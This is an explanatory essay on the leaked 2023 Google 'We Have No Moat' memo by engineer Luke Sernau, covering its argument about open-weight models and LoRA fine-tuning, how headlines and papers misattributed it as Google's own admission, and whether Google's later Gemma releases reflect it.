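# The Leaked "We Have No Moat" Memo and the Headlines That Called It Google's View

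## What the memo argued and how it was published

"We Have No Moat, And neither does OpenAI" is an internal Google memo from the spring of 2023 by Luke Sernau, a software engineer. He argued that AI models anyone could download and modify would overtake those of both Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The research newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked copy on 4 May 2023, and some headlines soon presented it as an admission by Google. The memo was authentic, but it gave one engineer's argument, which Google had not adopted.

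Those facts do not conflict. A document is authentic if it comes from the person or organisation it is attributed to, and official only if people with authority to speak or decide for the organisation issued or adopted it. Large companies produce a lot of writing that is authentic but not official, including this memo.

### From an internal post to a public newsletter

Sernau posted the document on an internal Google system in early April 2023, according to *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried. One source, who asked not to be named, told the reporters that employees shared it thousands of times over the following weeks. At some point an anonymous individual posted the text on a public Discord server and gave SemiAnalysis permission to republish it. SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*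 (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), without naming the author.

Readers that day had little evidence for judging whether the memo was real. In *Leaked Google document*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) called the source vague but thought the text looked real. He added that the analysis would stand on its own even if the memo were fake.

Bloomberg removed the doubt by that evening, American time. An early version of its story, Love, Metz and Alba's *Google behind in AI race, open-source communities a threat* (2023), did not name the memo's author, but the reporters had seen documentation that he was a senior software engineer at Google. A company spokesperson confirmed that an employee had written the text and said it was not an official strategy document. The Indian newspaper Business Standard carried that version at 6:58 a.m. local time on 5 May. An updated version, Bloomberg Law's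 *Google Falling Behind in AI Arms Race, Senior Engineer Warns* (2023), is time-stamped twenty minutes later and names Sernau, who did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. Baker City Herald's *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism* (2023) reported that his LinkedIn page listed him as working at Google since March 2019.

The memo ends with a timeline of open-model releases whose last entry is dated 15 April 2023, too late for a document posted in early April. The main text, however, refers to an event at the beginning of March as "barely a month" earlier, which fits early April well. SemiAnalysis said it had changed only the formatting and some links, so the late entry was presumably there when the text leaked. Probably Sernau kept adding to the timeline after he first posted the memo. If so, the public copy is later than the version his colleagues first read, and may differ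 from it in other places too.

### The publisher's note

Patel and Ahmad open their short note above the memo with its source, an anonymous individual who shared it on Discord and "has granted permission for its republication." They mention no permission from Sernau or Google. They describe the document as the work of a researcher within Google, a slightly grander description than Bloomberg's "senior software engineer."

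They then state that they have verified its authenticity, but don't say how. On the morning of 4 May, readers had to take this on trust until the spokesperson confirmed it. They say their only edits were formatting changes and the removal of links to internal web pages.

The publishers then write that the document is "only the opinion of a Google employee, not the entire firm." This clause has the most bearing on how to cite the memo, and it appeared above the memo's text on the page where it was first published.

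Finally, Patel and Ahmad said that they disagreed with the memo's argument and that other researchers they had asked disagreed too. They described themselves as simply a vessel for a document that raised interesting points. They promised to give their reasons for disagreeing in a separate piece for subscribers, so other readers could read the memo but not the publisher's case against it.

### What Sernau meant by a moat

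In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. The investor Warren Buffett popularized the metaphor. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, gives the usual examples of patents, a strong brand, a high cost of entry, and a size that lowers costs. In 1999, Buffett stressed "above all, the durability of that advantage." Sernau wrote that Google's models were still slightly better than the free ones, but he thought this advantage would not last.

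The free competitors he meant were open-weight models. A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's numbers and run the model on their own machine. A closed model, such as ChatGPT, is available only through its developer's service. Sernau used the common loose term "open source", but several of his examples had restrictive licences. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), from a university-based group that builds and compares chatbots, labels two of the models he praised, Vicuna and Koala, "Weights available; Non-commercial".

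### Step one: the LLaMA leak

Sernau's argument starts with the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers and government organisations, but Fortune (2023) reported that somebody soon leaked them to the message board 4chan, where anybody could get them. Sernau dates the leak to 3 March.

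The leaked LLaMA lacked the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Outsiders added it, and their pace clearly impressed him. By his timeline, one developer had the model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, on 12 March, though too slowly to be useful. Stanford released Alpaca, a version that followed instructions, on 13 March. Five days later, another developer had LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor.

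He saw a precedent in image generation. Stable Diffusion, an open model, had attracted product integrations, marketplaces and user interfaces that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never got, and he thought it had quickly pushed DALL-E towards irrelevance. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the same would happen with language models.

### Step two: cheap fine-tuning with LoRA

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Sernau attributed much of the outsiders' speed to a fine-tuning technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which he thought Google was neglecting.

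The method comes from Microsoft. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry in them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The original layer turns an input x into Wx, and the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx. B is all zeros when training begins, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

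The saving comes from the thinness of B and A. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

- The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries, and ordinary fine-tuning trains all of them.
- A LoRA update of rank 8 uses a B of 4,096 × 8 and an A of 8 × 4,096. Each has 32,768 entries, so the update trains 65,536 numbers.
- That is 256 times fewer.

The general count, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, is the rank multiplied by the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. Over a whole model the saving can be far larger, because one can adapt some matrices and skip the rest. Hu and colleagues did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 175 billion parameters. At rank 4, with only two kinds of matrix adapted, the file they had to store for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, roughly ten thousand times. Memory use during training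 fell much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, since the frozen model still has to sit in memory. (On the day of the leak The Next Platform, a computing trade site, described LoRA as finding the parameters that need changing. That is not quite right: LoRA changes none of the original parameters and adds new ones.)

Sernau also concluded that people could easily share the updates, because they are small files separate from the model. He thought this made them independent of Meta's licence, which is a legal opinion rather than a mathematical fact. Sharing them did become common. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules on public sites.

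The other consequence matters more to his case. He called LoRA "stackable", meaning that one contributor can add dialogue on top of another's instruction tuning, and that many low-rank updates can add up to a full-rank change. He is right about the algebra, since two rank-8 updates can sum to a matrix of rank 16, and 512 of them could in principle reach the full rank of 4,096. But this only shows that the accumulated change can take any form. Whether each improvement survives the next one has to be tested by experiment, and Sernau gave no measurements of this.

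### Step three: why small models would win

Because fine-tuning was cheap and fast, Sernau argued, improvements to small models would accumulate and soon outweigh the head start that size gives a large model. The rest of his argument depends on this claim. An update cost about $100 for the popular model sizes and took less than a day to train, so almost anyone with an idea could try it and share the result. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch also loses whatever people have built on top of the old one. He added that outsiders were saving time with small, carefully chosen datasets, many of which Google could also use for free.

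The memo's argument is persuasive as an account of March 2023. Its forecast also depends on two assumptions that six weeks of releases could not establish: that the improvements would keep adding up, and that nothing only a very large training run can provide would matter much.

If the memo's technical conclusion is right, its commercial one follows. Sernau wrote that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones were comparable in quality. He also argued that Google could not protect itself by keeping secrets, because its researchers regularly left for competitors and took what they knew with them, and research institutions around the world could now explore more ideas than Google could. Individuals could experiment with the leaked weights at once, he added, because they had less to fear from a non-commercial licence than a corporation did.

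### Step four: what Google should do

Sernau thought Meta was the one clear winner so far, though it had not planned to be. Most of the outside work used LLaMA's architecture, so Meta could build the results into its own products. He wanted Google to put itself in that position deliberately by owning the platform on which other people innovate, as it had with Chrome and Android.

He recommended making it easier for outside developers to connect their work to Google's and "publishing the model weights for small ULM variants" (ULM was a Google model family). He did not ask Google to release its largest models, so the proposal was more modest than the title might suggest. He accepted that Google would lose some control over how people used the small models, but thought this hardly mattered because anyone with an unsanctioned purpose could already choose a free model.

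The memo discusses OpenAI only in a short epilogue. He wrote that the company was making the same mistake and that open alternatives would eventually eclipse it "unless they change their stance."

### The memo's figures

Sernau wrote in the memo that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters "that we struggle with at $10M and 540B." The $100 paid only for fine-tuning. Meta had already paid to train the underlying model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for which LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) lists 135,000 hours of graphics processor time. The comparison fairly describes what an outsider had to spend in March 2023 but understates the full cost of making such a model.

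His evidence on quality came from three chatbots. The memo's chart came from LMSYS's test of Vicuna, a LLaMA model it had fine-tuned for about $300 on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. With ChatGPT set at 100%, the chart puts LLaMA at 68%, Alpaca at 76%, Vicuna at 92% and Google's own chatbot, Bard, at 93%. LMSYS put 80 questions to the chatbots and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, mark the answers out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific", and Sernau used the chart although he called the method "suspect". He also labelled Alpaca and Vicuna as one week apart and dated Vicuna's release to 19 March, but LMSYS's announcement is dated 30 March, seventeen days after Alpaca's release.

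Sernau cited human judges for Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost $100 to train. He reported that more than half the time, they either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. His heading said that real people "Can't Tell the Difference", but the figure does not show this. It combines ties with Koala's wins, so it could be the same even if ChatGPT won nearly half of all comparisons and Koala won very few.

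The third was Open Assistant, a volunteer project. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project's chatbot won 48.3% of comparisons with ChatGPT and lost 51.7%, excluding ties. Sernau listed this under "Open Source RLHF at ChatGPT Levels". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using people's rankings of its answers. The chatbot in the comparison was a version of the open model Pythia-12B fine-tuned without RLHF, and the project's RLHF models were still in development.

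Between 24 April and 8 May, around the time the memo leaked, LMSYS collected a larger set of human votes, about 13,000, from people who compared two anonymous chatbots at a time. It turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free ChatGPT, scored 1155, Vicuna 1083, Koala 1022 and Open Assistant's Pythia model 928. By the standard Elo formula, a gap of 227 points means that GPT-3.5-turbo should beat the Open Assistant model in about 79% of the matches that are not ties, far more than 51.7%. Against Vicuna the expected share is about 60%, which is much closer to the slight edge that Sernau described. He could not have seen these votes when he wrote the memo. LMSYS reported a "substantial gap" between closed and open models but remained very optimistic that the open ones could catch up.

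## How headlines and later papers attributed the memo

When news sites took up the memo on 5 May 2023, anyone writing about it could have known that it was one employee's opinion, because SemiAnalysis had put this above the text. Some writers passed it on, and others turned the employee into Google. Three questions help to tell their reports apart:

- Who is speaking in the headline: Google, a Google engineer or a document?
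- Which verb introduces the argument: "claims", "warns", "admits" or something else?
- Does the article tell readers that the memo is one person's view?

Attributions to "a document" are the hardest to judge, because "a leaked Google document" can mean either a document that came from inside Google or one that states Google's view. A headline has no room to explain which is meant, so the explanation has to be in the article.

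### Why "admits" does more than "claims"

If a newspaper writes that an engineer "claims" Google is falling behind, it reports only that he said so. "Warns" suggests slightly more belief in him, though people can warn of things that never happen. "Admits" presents what he said as true, so "He admitted that Google was falling behind, but it wasn't" sounds like a mistake, while the same sentence with "claimed" sounds normal. Even a report that Google has not admitted to falling behind suggests that it is.

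The verb in "Google admits" also presents the memo's content as a concession, something the speaker would rather have kept quiet. People reasonably give concessions extra weight because few companies invent weaknesses of their own, so a real admission by Google would be strong evidence. But Google conceded nothing in the memo, and Sernau probably didn't either. He was arguing for a change of strategy, and Google's weakness was his main reason for one, so he had a motive to stress it. He may still have been right, but "admits" would be a poor description of his argument even in a headline that named him as the speaker.

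"Acknowledges" and "reveals" both imply that what follows is true. IBTimes UK's *Senior Google engineer reveals who the tech giant's real competition is* names the right speaker but treats his answer as settled. Marketing AI Institute's *Leaked Google Memo* used "reveals" accurately, for the news that "at least one senior software engineer" was worried about losing to open source. He was worried, whether or not he had good reason to be.

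### From "someone at Google" to "Google admitted"

The most accurate headline is The Decoder's *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race*. It attributes the view to one person and leaves open whether that person is right. Near the top of the article, The Decoder wrote that the document "likely represents a single opinion within Google" and that nothing indicated it would influence the company's strategy. The Decoder called the author anonymous and credited SemiAnalysis with verifying the text, so it apparently attributed the memo correctly without Bloomberg's reporting.

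Gizmodo's *Senior Google Engineer Claims Company’s AI Lacks ‘Secret Sauce’* attributes the memo nearly as well. The article explains that the memo isn't official strategy and that such documents routinely circulate inside the company. Its opening sentence is less precise, saying that Google's AI releases lack a spark and that "even the engineers inside the company know it." This attributes one engineer's claim to several engineers and presents it as fact.

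Other outlets put the attribution at the end of the headline. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) ends with "senior engineer warns", and Business Insider's *Google and OpenAI will lose the AI arms race to open-source engineers* (2023) ends with "a Googler said in a leaked document". Business Insider correctly attributes the forecast to an employee but makes it sound more certain than he did. Sernau wrote that the two companies weren't positioned to win, and he recommended changes he thought would help Google. The article credits him throughout but never mentions that the company might not share his view.

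In the British newspaper The Independent, Griffin (2023) ended the headline of *Google and ChatGPT face major threat from open source community* with "leaked document warns". His article attributes the claims to the document and mentions only in the second-to-last paragraph that it came from a single researcher. It also calls the document a "report" several times, which makes it sound like work that somebody at Google had commissioned.

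Harrison Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism, *Leaked Google Memo Shows Fear of Losing the AI Race*, repeatedly called the memo's author, Sernau, a "Google exec", though he was a senior software engineer. The difference matters because executives can set policy, so readers may reasonably take an executive's fears for the company's. But the article also repeated NBC's report that a Google spokesperson had cautioned that these were only one person's thoughts.

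Fortune printed the Bloomberg story by Love and colleagues under a headline that included "Top Google engineer admits tech giant is falling behind". "Top" exaggerates "senior", an ordinary job grade at large software companies. The bigger problem is "admits", which doesn't come from the story, where Sernau "asserted" and "argued". Bloomberg Law ran the updated story with "Senior Engineer Warns", and a separate Fortune article that day, about Warren Buffett and moats, used "claimed".

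Search Engine Journal, a trade site for search marketers, goes further in *Leaked Google Memo Admits Defeat By Open Source AI*. The article says "they admit" that they cannot compete and have already lost the struggle for AI dominance. "They" could refer to one unnamed author, but one engineer cannot lose that struggle, so here it must mean the company. The article mentions "the author of the memo" several times but never tells readers that the author and Google might disagree, and it describes Google as scared and having nightmares. It links at the bottom to SemiAnalysis, which includes that caveat.

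The marketing company Thrive Agency described "a leaked internal memo between executives" in which "Google admitted" that open source had surpassed it. A few paragraphs later it named one employee, Sernau, as the author, apparently without noticing the conflict. Thrive also told readers that Google "is now considering releasing its projects on an open source basis" and advised them to expect a pivot. This overstated Sernau's recommendation and presented it as the company's plan.

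Thrive may have picked up this reading from Search Engine Journal, which it recommends to readers as a reliable source. Both articles mention releasing projects "on an open source basis", but Search Engine Journal says only that Google "may in the near future try" this. Another marketing site, JDM Web Technologies, wrote that in a leaked internal memo "the tech giant openly acknowledged being defeated", though a leaked internal memo does not seem to be an open acknowledgment by the company.

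| Article | Speaker in the headline | Verb | Tells readers it is one person's view or unofficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Someone at Google | thinks | Yes |
| Gizmodo | Senior Google engineer | claims | Yes |
| Business Insider | A Googler | said | No |
| Griffin, The Independent | Leaked document | warns | No |
| Harrison Dupré, Futurism | Leaked Google memo | shows | Yes |
| Love and colleagues, Fortune | Top Google engineer | admits | No |
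| Search Engine Journal | Leaked Google memo | admits | No |

A dozen or so articles are too few to show how often the press misattributed the memo. In these, the large news outlets attributed the claim to an engineer or a document, while a trade site and two marketing companies presented it as Google's own admission. This is only a tendency, since SiliconANGLE, also a trade site, and Marketing AI Institute, which writes for marketers, both attributed it correctly. Accurate headlines and caveats also did not always go together, as Business Insider and Futurism show in opposite ways.

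### The headline that came first

Part of the confusion probably started with SemiAnalysis, where Patel and Ahmad gave their page the headline *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They may have meant "Google" as a label for where the document came from, but headlines also normally show who is speaking by putting a name before a quotation. The coding site Finxter added "says" in its own headline, *Google Says “We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI”*.

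The subheading, which begins "Leaked Internal Google Document Claims", was more careful. It correctly uses the verb "claims" and at least attributes the view to a document. But people who share or cite a page usually repeat its headline and omit the subheading and the publisher's note.

Sernau's use of "we" made it easier to mistake the memo for Google's view. He was writing for colleagues, and employees commonly say "we" when they mean their company. Those colleagues would have read "we aren't positioned to win this arms race" as one engineer talking about his workplace, but when the sentence is quoted after the word "Google", it sounds like a statement by the company.

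### Two copies of one Bloomberg story

The South African technology site TechCentral and Fortune both carried the story by Love, Metz and Alba, but with different details. TechCentral's copy follows the early version, which does not name Sernau but reports that the Google spokesman confirmed the memo and said it "was not an official company strategy document".

Fortune's copy names Sernau and describes how the memo spread inside Google, but it lacks the spokesman's confirmation and his statement about the memo's status. Further down, it reports that "the spokesperson for Google" had nothing to say about the memo's argument, although it hasn't mentioned a spokesperson before. TechCentral's copy introduces him before the matching sentence. Fortune's text therefore seems to come from a version that included the missing passage. The two copies don't show who removed it, or why.

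Fortune's readers learned more about who wrote the memo and less about its standing, under a headline that included the word "admits". TechCentral's headline, "Google is 'falling behind' in the AI arms race", puts quotation marks around two words that appear neither in the memo nor in the story. Anyone citing Bloomberg for what Google said about the memo should therefore compare more than one copy.

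### When the attribution reaches research papers

In *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models*, Carolan, Fennelly and Smeaton (2024) mistakenly wrote that Google had acknowledged the limitations of proprietary models and accepted that open-source models would soon replicate or surpass its own. Later papers can keep citing an error like this after the mistaken headlines have faded.

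Carolan and colleagues cite two sources for this passage, a 2023 LinkedIn article by Nikita Khudov on proprietary and open-source models and the SemiAnalysis page. The LinkedIn article may have supplied some of the wording, but the passage clearly draws on the memo. They write that open-source innovations had addressed challenges Google was already grappling with. Sernau had written that those innovations "directly solve problems we're still struggling with," and the passage replaces his "we" with Google.

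Carolan and colleagues' sentence fails all three parts of the test, since it names Google as the speaker, uses the verb "acknowledge" and includes no caveat. In one respect it is worse than the Search Engine Journal headline, which at least includes the words "leaked" and "memo", so readers can wonder who wrote it. The passage mentions no memo, leak or engineer, so readers have to open the reference to find out that the company made no such statement. Newcomers to a field also rely on review articles for facts they can safely repeat.

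*The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), a study of how developers use the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the source fairly, if briefly, as "a leaked Google memo", but misquotes it. The paper puts quotation marks around "no moat around closed-source AI development" and around a prediction that open-source solutions will "out-compete companies like Google or OpenAI". Neither phrase is in the memo. Both read like somebody's summary, and the second resembles SemiAnalysis's subheading, which the publishers presumably wrote. The first also widens Sernau's claim that Google and OpenAI had no moat to cover every company that keeps its models closed.

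### Patel and Ahmad as authors

Papers can also describe the memo correctly and still credit it to the wrong people. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a 2023 working paper on competition published by the Brookings Institution, Vipra and Korinek accurately called it "a leaked memo from a senior engineer at Google" and reported what it "claimed". But when they later summarised its argument, they cited "Patel and Ahmad 2023". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on the risks and benefits of releasing model weights, names the same two people as authors in its reference list. Carolan and colleagues credit Dylan Patel alone. Three papers are too few to show how common this error is.

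A researcher or citation software probably copied the byline on the SemiAnalysis page. No other name was available on 4 May 2023, but Bloomberg identified Sernau as the author within a day, and all three papers came out months later.

The mistake matters more here than for most republished documents because the publishers had said above the text that they disagreed with it, so a reader who knows only the citation will credit them with a view they rejected. Vipra and Korinek's paper also cites "Patel 2023" for an estimate that training a model with ten trillion parameters in three months would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This is very likely the same Dylan Patel. If so, the paper cites him for his estimate of how expensive very large models will be and also wrongly names him as co-author of an argument that small, cheap models will beat them.

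An accurate reference would name the writer and the publisher separately: Luke Sernau, "We Have No Moat, And neither does OpenAI", internal Google document, published by SemiAnalysis, 4 May 2023. Patel and Ahmad are the right people to cite for the note above the memo.

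## Whether the memo was ever Google's position

An accurate reference names Sernau as the memo's author, but companies sometimes take up a view that an employee wrote down first. The memo could have become Google's position in any of three ways:

- Its author had the authority to set strategy.
- People with that authority adopted it later.
- Google acted on it, with or without saying so.

Sernau was a senior software engineer and had no authority to set Google's position. In 2023, the executives who did have it spoke and acted against his argument. Google has released small open-weight models since 2024, much as he advised, so it is harder to rule out that the company acted on the memo. But Google could have released them for other reasons, and the releases matter here only if the memo helped cause them.

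### Memos from people who could give orders

In May 2023 The Economist compared Sernau's memo with two famous ones from other technology companies. One was "The Internet Tidal Wave", which Bill Gates wrote in 1995 as Microsoft's chief executive. He told his senior staff that the internet now had the highest importance, and because he was their boss, the memo was official as soon as he sent it.

The wording of Sernau's memo is fairly certain, but the memo was not Google policy. By contrast, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and chief executive, set company policy in about 2002 when he ordered teams to share data and functions with one another only through software interfaces (APIs). The exact wording of his order is uncertain because outsiders know it mainly from Steve Yegge, a former Amazon engineer who wrote it down from memory in 2011 and added a joke of his own at the end.

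Yegge's 2011 post is the closer match. He wrote it for his colleagues at Google but made it public by mistake. He complained that Google did not understand platforms, meaning products that other people can build on, and Sernau gave the company similar advice twelve years later. Both were engineers criticising their employer to their colleagues, and neither could order the changes he wanted.

Latent Space's *No Moat* (2023), the notes to a podcast for AI engineers, also compares the two, but treats Sernau's memo as showing Google's "internal panic". One engineer's memo is weak evidence of panic across a company, especially since outsiders see only leaked documents and people are more likely to leak an alarming memo than a reassuring one.

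### What the spokesman's statement settles

A Google spokesman confirmed to Bloomberg that the memo was authentic but said it was not official. TechCentral reported that he had no comment on its content, so citing him as rebutting the memo overstates what he said.

A company embarrassed by a leak might call the document unofficial even if it reflected the company's position, so it is worth looking for evidence that doesn't depend on Google's press office.

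The memo itself offers some evidence that it did not state Google's position, because it urged the company to change its strategy. Sernau thought Google was underusing LoRA, treating small models as "an afterthought" and "ignoring" the open-source community. He was writing for colleagues, so he had little reason to misdescribe what Google was doing.

This alone doesn't settle the matter, since Gates also wanted his company to change course. But Gates announced a decision, whereas Sernau only made recommendations. He wrote about what Google "should" do and said that publishing weights would "probably" be uncomfortable. He assigned no work and set no deadlines.

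### The decision to publish less

When he wrote the memo, Google was moving away from the openness he recommended. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company. The Washington Post reported this in May, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* (2023). Dean had until then encouraged his researchers to publish freely, and they had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019. According to The Decoder's summary of the same report, they could now share research only once it was part of a product, because of ChatGPT's success.

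Dean's announcement was internal, like Sernau's memo, and the public learned of it from the press. It was still official, because Dean had the authority to tell those researchers what to do.

The Decoder suggested that the memo could be a direct response to Dean, which is plausible but unproven. The timing fits, as Sernau posted it about two months later, and he wrote that keeping Google's technology secret "was always a tenuous proposition." But he never mentions the new rule, and he presents the LLaMA leak as the event that changed his mind about Google's prospects.

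Dean's February decision restricted the sharing of research, while Sernau's most concrete proposal was to publish model weights. A company can describe a model in a paper and keep the weights, or release the weights and reveal little about the training. So the decision does not strictly contradict the proposal, though it plainly goes against Sernau's wider view that secrecy wasn't worth much.

### Pichai and Hassabis

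In their story on the memo, Love and colleagues quoted Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, as saying on a recent earnings call that Google's AI investments and breakthroughs "have positioned us well." The remark reads like an answer to Sernau, who had written that "we aren't positioned to win."

Alphabet's *2023 Q1 Earnings Call* (2023) took place on 25 April, nine days before SemiAnalysis published the memo, so it was not a reply to the leak. Pichai could have seen the memo inside Google by then, but he did not refer to it in his prepared remarks.

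The call is still good evidence of Google's strategy. Pichai listed three areas of opportunity, and the first was to keep developing state-of-the-art large language models. He also told investors that Google was combining its two main AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, and would pool its computing resources behind them to "develop the most capable AI systems safely and responsibly." Sernau, by contrast, had told his colleagues, "Giant models are slowing us down."

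When Pichai praised Google's "open approach to AI development", he was talking about its cloud business, where companies such as Midjourney train their own models on hardware they rent from Google. The phrase therefore sounds closer to the memo than it was. Developers could use Google's own PaLM models through an API, which gave them the models' answers but not the weights. All this shows which strategy the company had chosen, but it is not evidence that Sernau was wrong, because chief executives usually sound confident in front of investors.

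Demis Hassabis responded to the memo directly two months after the leak. He was by then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the division that the merger had created. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (Patel, 2023), a podcast interview released on 10 July, Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge asked him whether the memo was real.

Hassabis said he thought so. Google's engineers often write documents, he explained, and sometimes one leaks and goes viral. "I wouldn't take it too seriously," he said. "These are just opinions." He added that he had not read this one in detail but disagreed with its conclusions. (The Verge's summary of the episode has him calling the memo part of Google's "debate culture", which seems to be a paraphrase, since he doesn't use the phrase in his answer.)

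His admission that he hadn't read the memo closely makes him a poor critic of Sernau's argument, and he did not discuss LoRA, small models or the cost of fine-tuning in his answer. But the admission strengthens the evidence that the memo wasn't Google's strategy. If Google had adopted it, the head of its AI division would surely have read it with some care.

Hassabis said Google had a long record of open work, including AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. His reasons for not opening everything were Google's commercial interests and the danger that "bad actors" would misuse powerful systems they could not have built themselves. Sernau had dismissed that kind of control as "a fiction". Hassabis also expected Google's researchers to keep making the key breakthroughs ("I would bet on us"), while Sernau expected them to keep leaving for competitors.

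### Thousands of shares

The first reason to give the memo more weight is that employees reportedly shared it thousands of times, which is a lot for a post by one engineer.

People share documents they agree with, but also ones they find provocative or want someone to rebut. Bloomberg's unnamed source gave no breakdown of who had shared the memo or what they wrote when sharing it. Even if every share had meant agreement, a few thousand shares would represent a small part of a workforce of well over 100,000, and those employees' agreement would not have made the memo Google's strategy.

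The figure makes it likely that some influential people read the memo in those weeks, probably including someone senior in Google's AI groups. The memo could therefore have influenced policy, and Gemma is the best candidate for a result.

### Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Doolpa's *Google Releases Gemma 4* (2026) dates the first release to February 2024, about ten months after Sernau posted his memo. Gemma 2 followed in June 2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025, and, according to The Next Web (2026), Gemma 4 in April 2026.

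Google's Gemma models closely resemble the small open-weight models that Sernau wanted the company to release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes "lightweight, open models" that share their technology with Gemini, the company's main model family. The four Gemma 4 models that Google released in April have between 2 billion and 31 billion parameters, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* (2026). In June Google added a 12-billion-parameter version for laptops, which Lacombe and Martins (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*.

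Sernau had also said that Google would have to give up some control. The Decoder noted that Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell the models with few conditions.

Many outside developers have built on Gemma, which was the point of Sernau's proposal. The Next Web counted more than 100,000 community-made variants and 400 million downloads by April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, celebrated the billionth download in August. Google also uses the two smallest versions of Gemma 4 as the foundation for Gemini Nano 4, its model for Android phones. Sernau had envied Meta's ability to reuse outsiders' improvements. A shared foundation should make this easier for Google, though it doesn't prove that Google has done it.

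Google is still adding to the Gemma family. At the start of December 2026, it released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). The newest model is MedGemma 2, for developers of clinical tools, which Mohta and Golden (2026) presented in *Introducing MedGemma 2* on 3 December.

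Google eventually did something very like what Sernau recommended, but that does not show that he persuaded anyone. Google had published the weights of language models long before his memo, including BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019, so Gemma was partly a return to an earlier practice. Meta also gave Google a new reason to release weights, independent of the memo, when it released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially.

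Hassabis's interview suggests another way Google could have reached the same decision. He said he thought open access was acceptable "right now" because the systems were not yet powerful enough to be very risky, but he expected governments to have to consider restrictions as the models improved. Someone with that view could reject the memo's conclusions and still approve the release of a small open model seven months later.

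Crediting the memo with Gemma would require a source that connects them, such as a planning document that cites the memo or an account by someone involved in the decision. Sernau's recollections would help less, because he could say who wrote to him about the memo but might not know why executives approved Gemma.

Even if such a source turned up, it would show only that Google adopted one of Sernau's recommendations, not that it agreed it had no moat. A company that felt secure in its best models might give away small ones to attract developers, and Google has kept its best ones closed. Engadget called Gemini 3 Pro proprietary when it reported the release of Gemma 4, and in late 2026 Google DeepMind's website listed only Gemma under "Open models", with Gemini elsewhere in the menu. Keeping the largest models closed is compatible with Sernau's proposals, since he never asked Google to open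 them, but it fits badly with his belief that maintaining them put Google at a disadvantage.

Google's spending also fits badly with the memo. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) put the company's capital expenditure for 2026 at upward of $180 billion, six times the 2022 figure, though this pays for much more than training giant models. Sernau might have approved of Google's choice, reported in the same article, to launch the fast, cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash at its May developer conference rather than a huge new model. But Flash belongs to the closed Gemini family, and Google wanted a model it could afford to run in products with billions of users.

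"A few labs are really at the frontier," Pichai said of the competition that week, "and then there's a big gap." That is hard to reconcile with the memo. He may have been wrong about the size of the gap, but as chief executive he had the authority to state Google's view.

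## What the memo can prove about open models and competition

Google never adopted the memo, so anyone who cites it is relying on Sernau's reasoning and on whatever weight an insider's opinion deserves. People have mostly used it to support some part of this argument:

1. Someone placed to know said that the developers of closed models have no moat.
2. His technical claims were right.
3. So open-weight models will keep closing the gap.
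4. So AI markets are open to competition and need little intervention.

Few writers defend all four steps, and Sernau didn't take the last one himself, since the memo doesn't discuss regulators or competition law. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, uses the memo in its post *We Have No Moat* to illustrate the "breakneck" pace of open-source AI, and attributes it to "an unnamed Google AI engineer". *The AI Community Building the Future?* uses the memo's title as a heading for its account of how open models emerged, and cites the memo to support the idea that such models might challenge the largest technology companies. Vipra and Korinek cite the memo mainly to disagree with it.

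### What an engineer's opinion is worth

Sernau was well placed to know about Google, but the first premise is about the whole industry. He relied on public releases for that premise and offered no inside information about OpenAI's technology. His job at Google also didn't let him know how the industry would develop.

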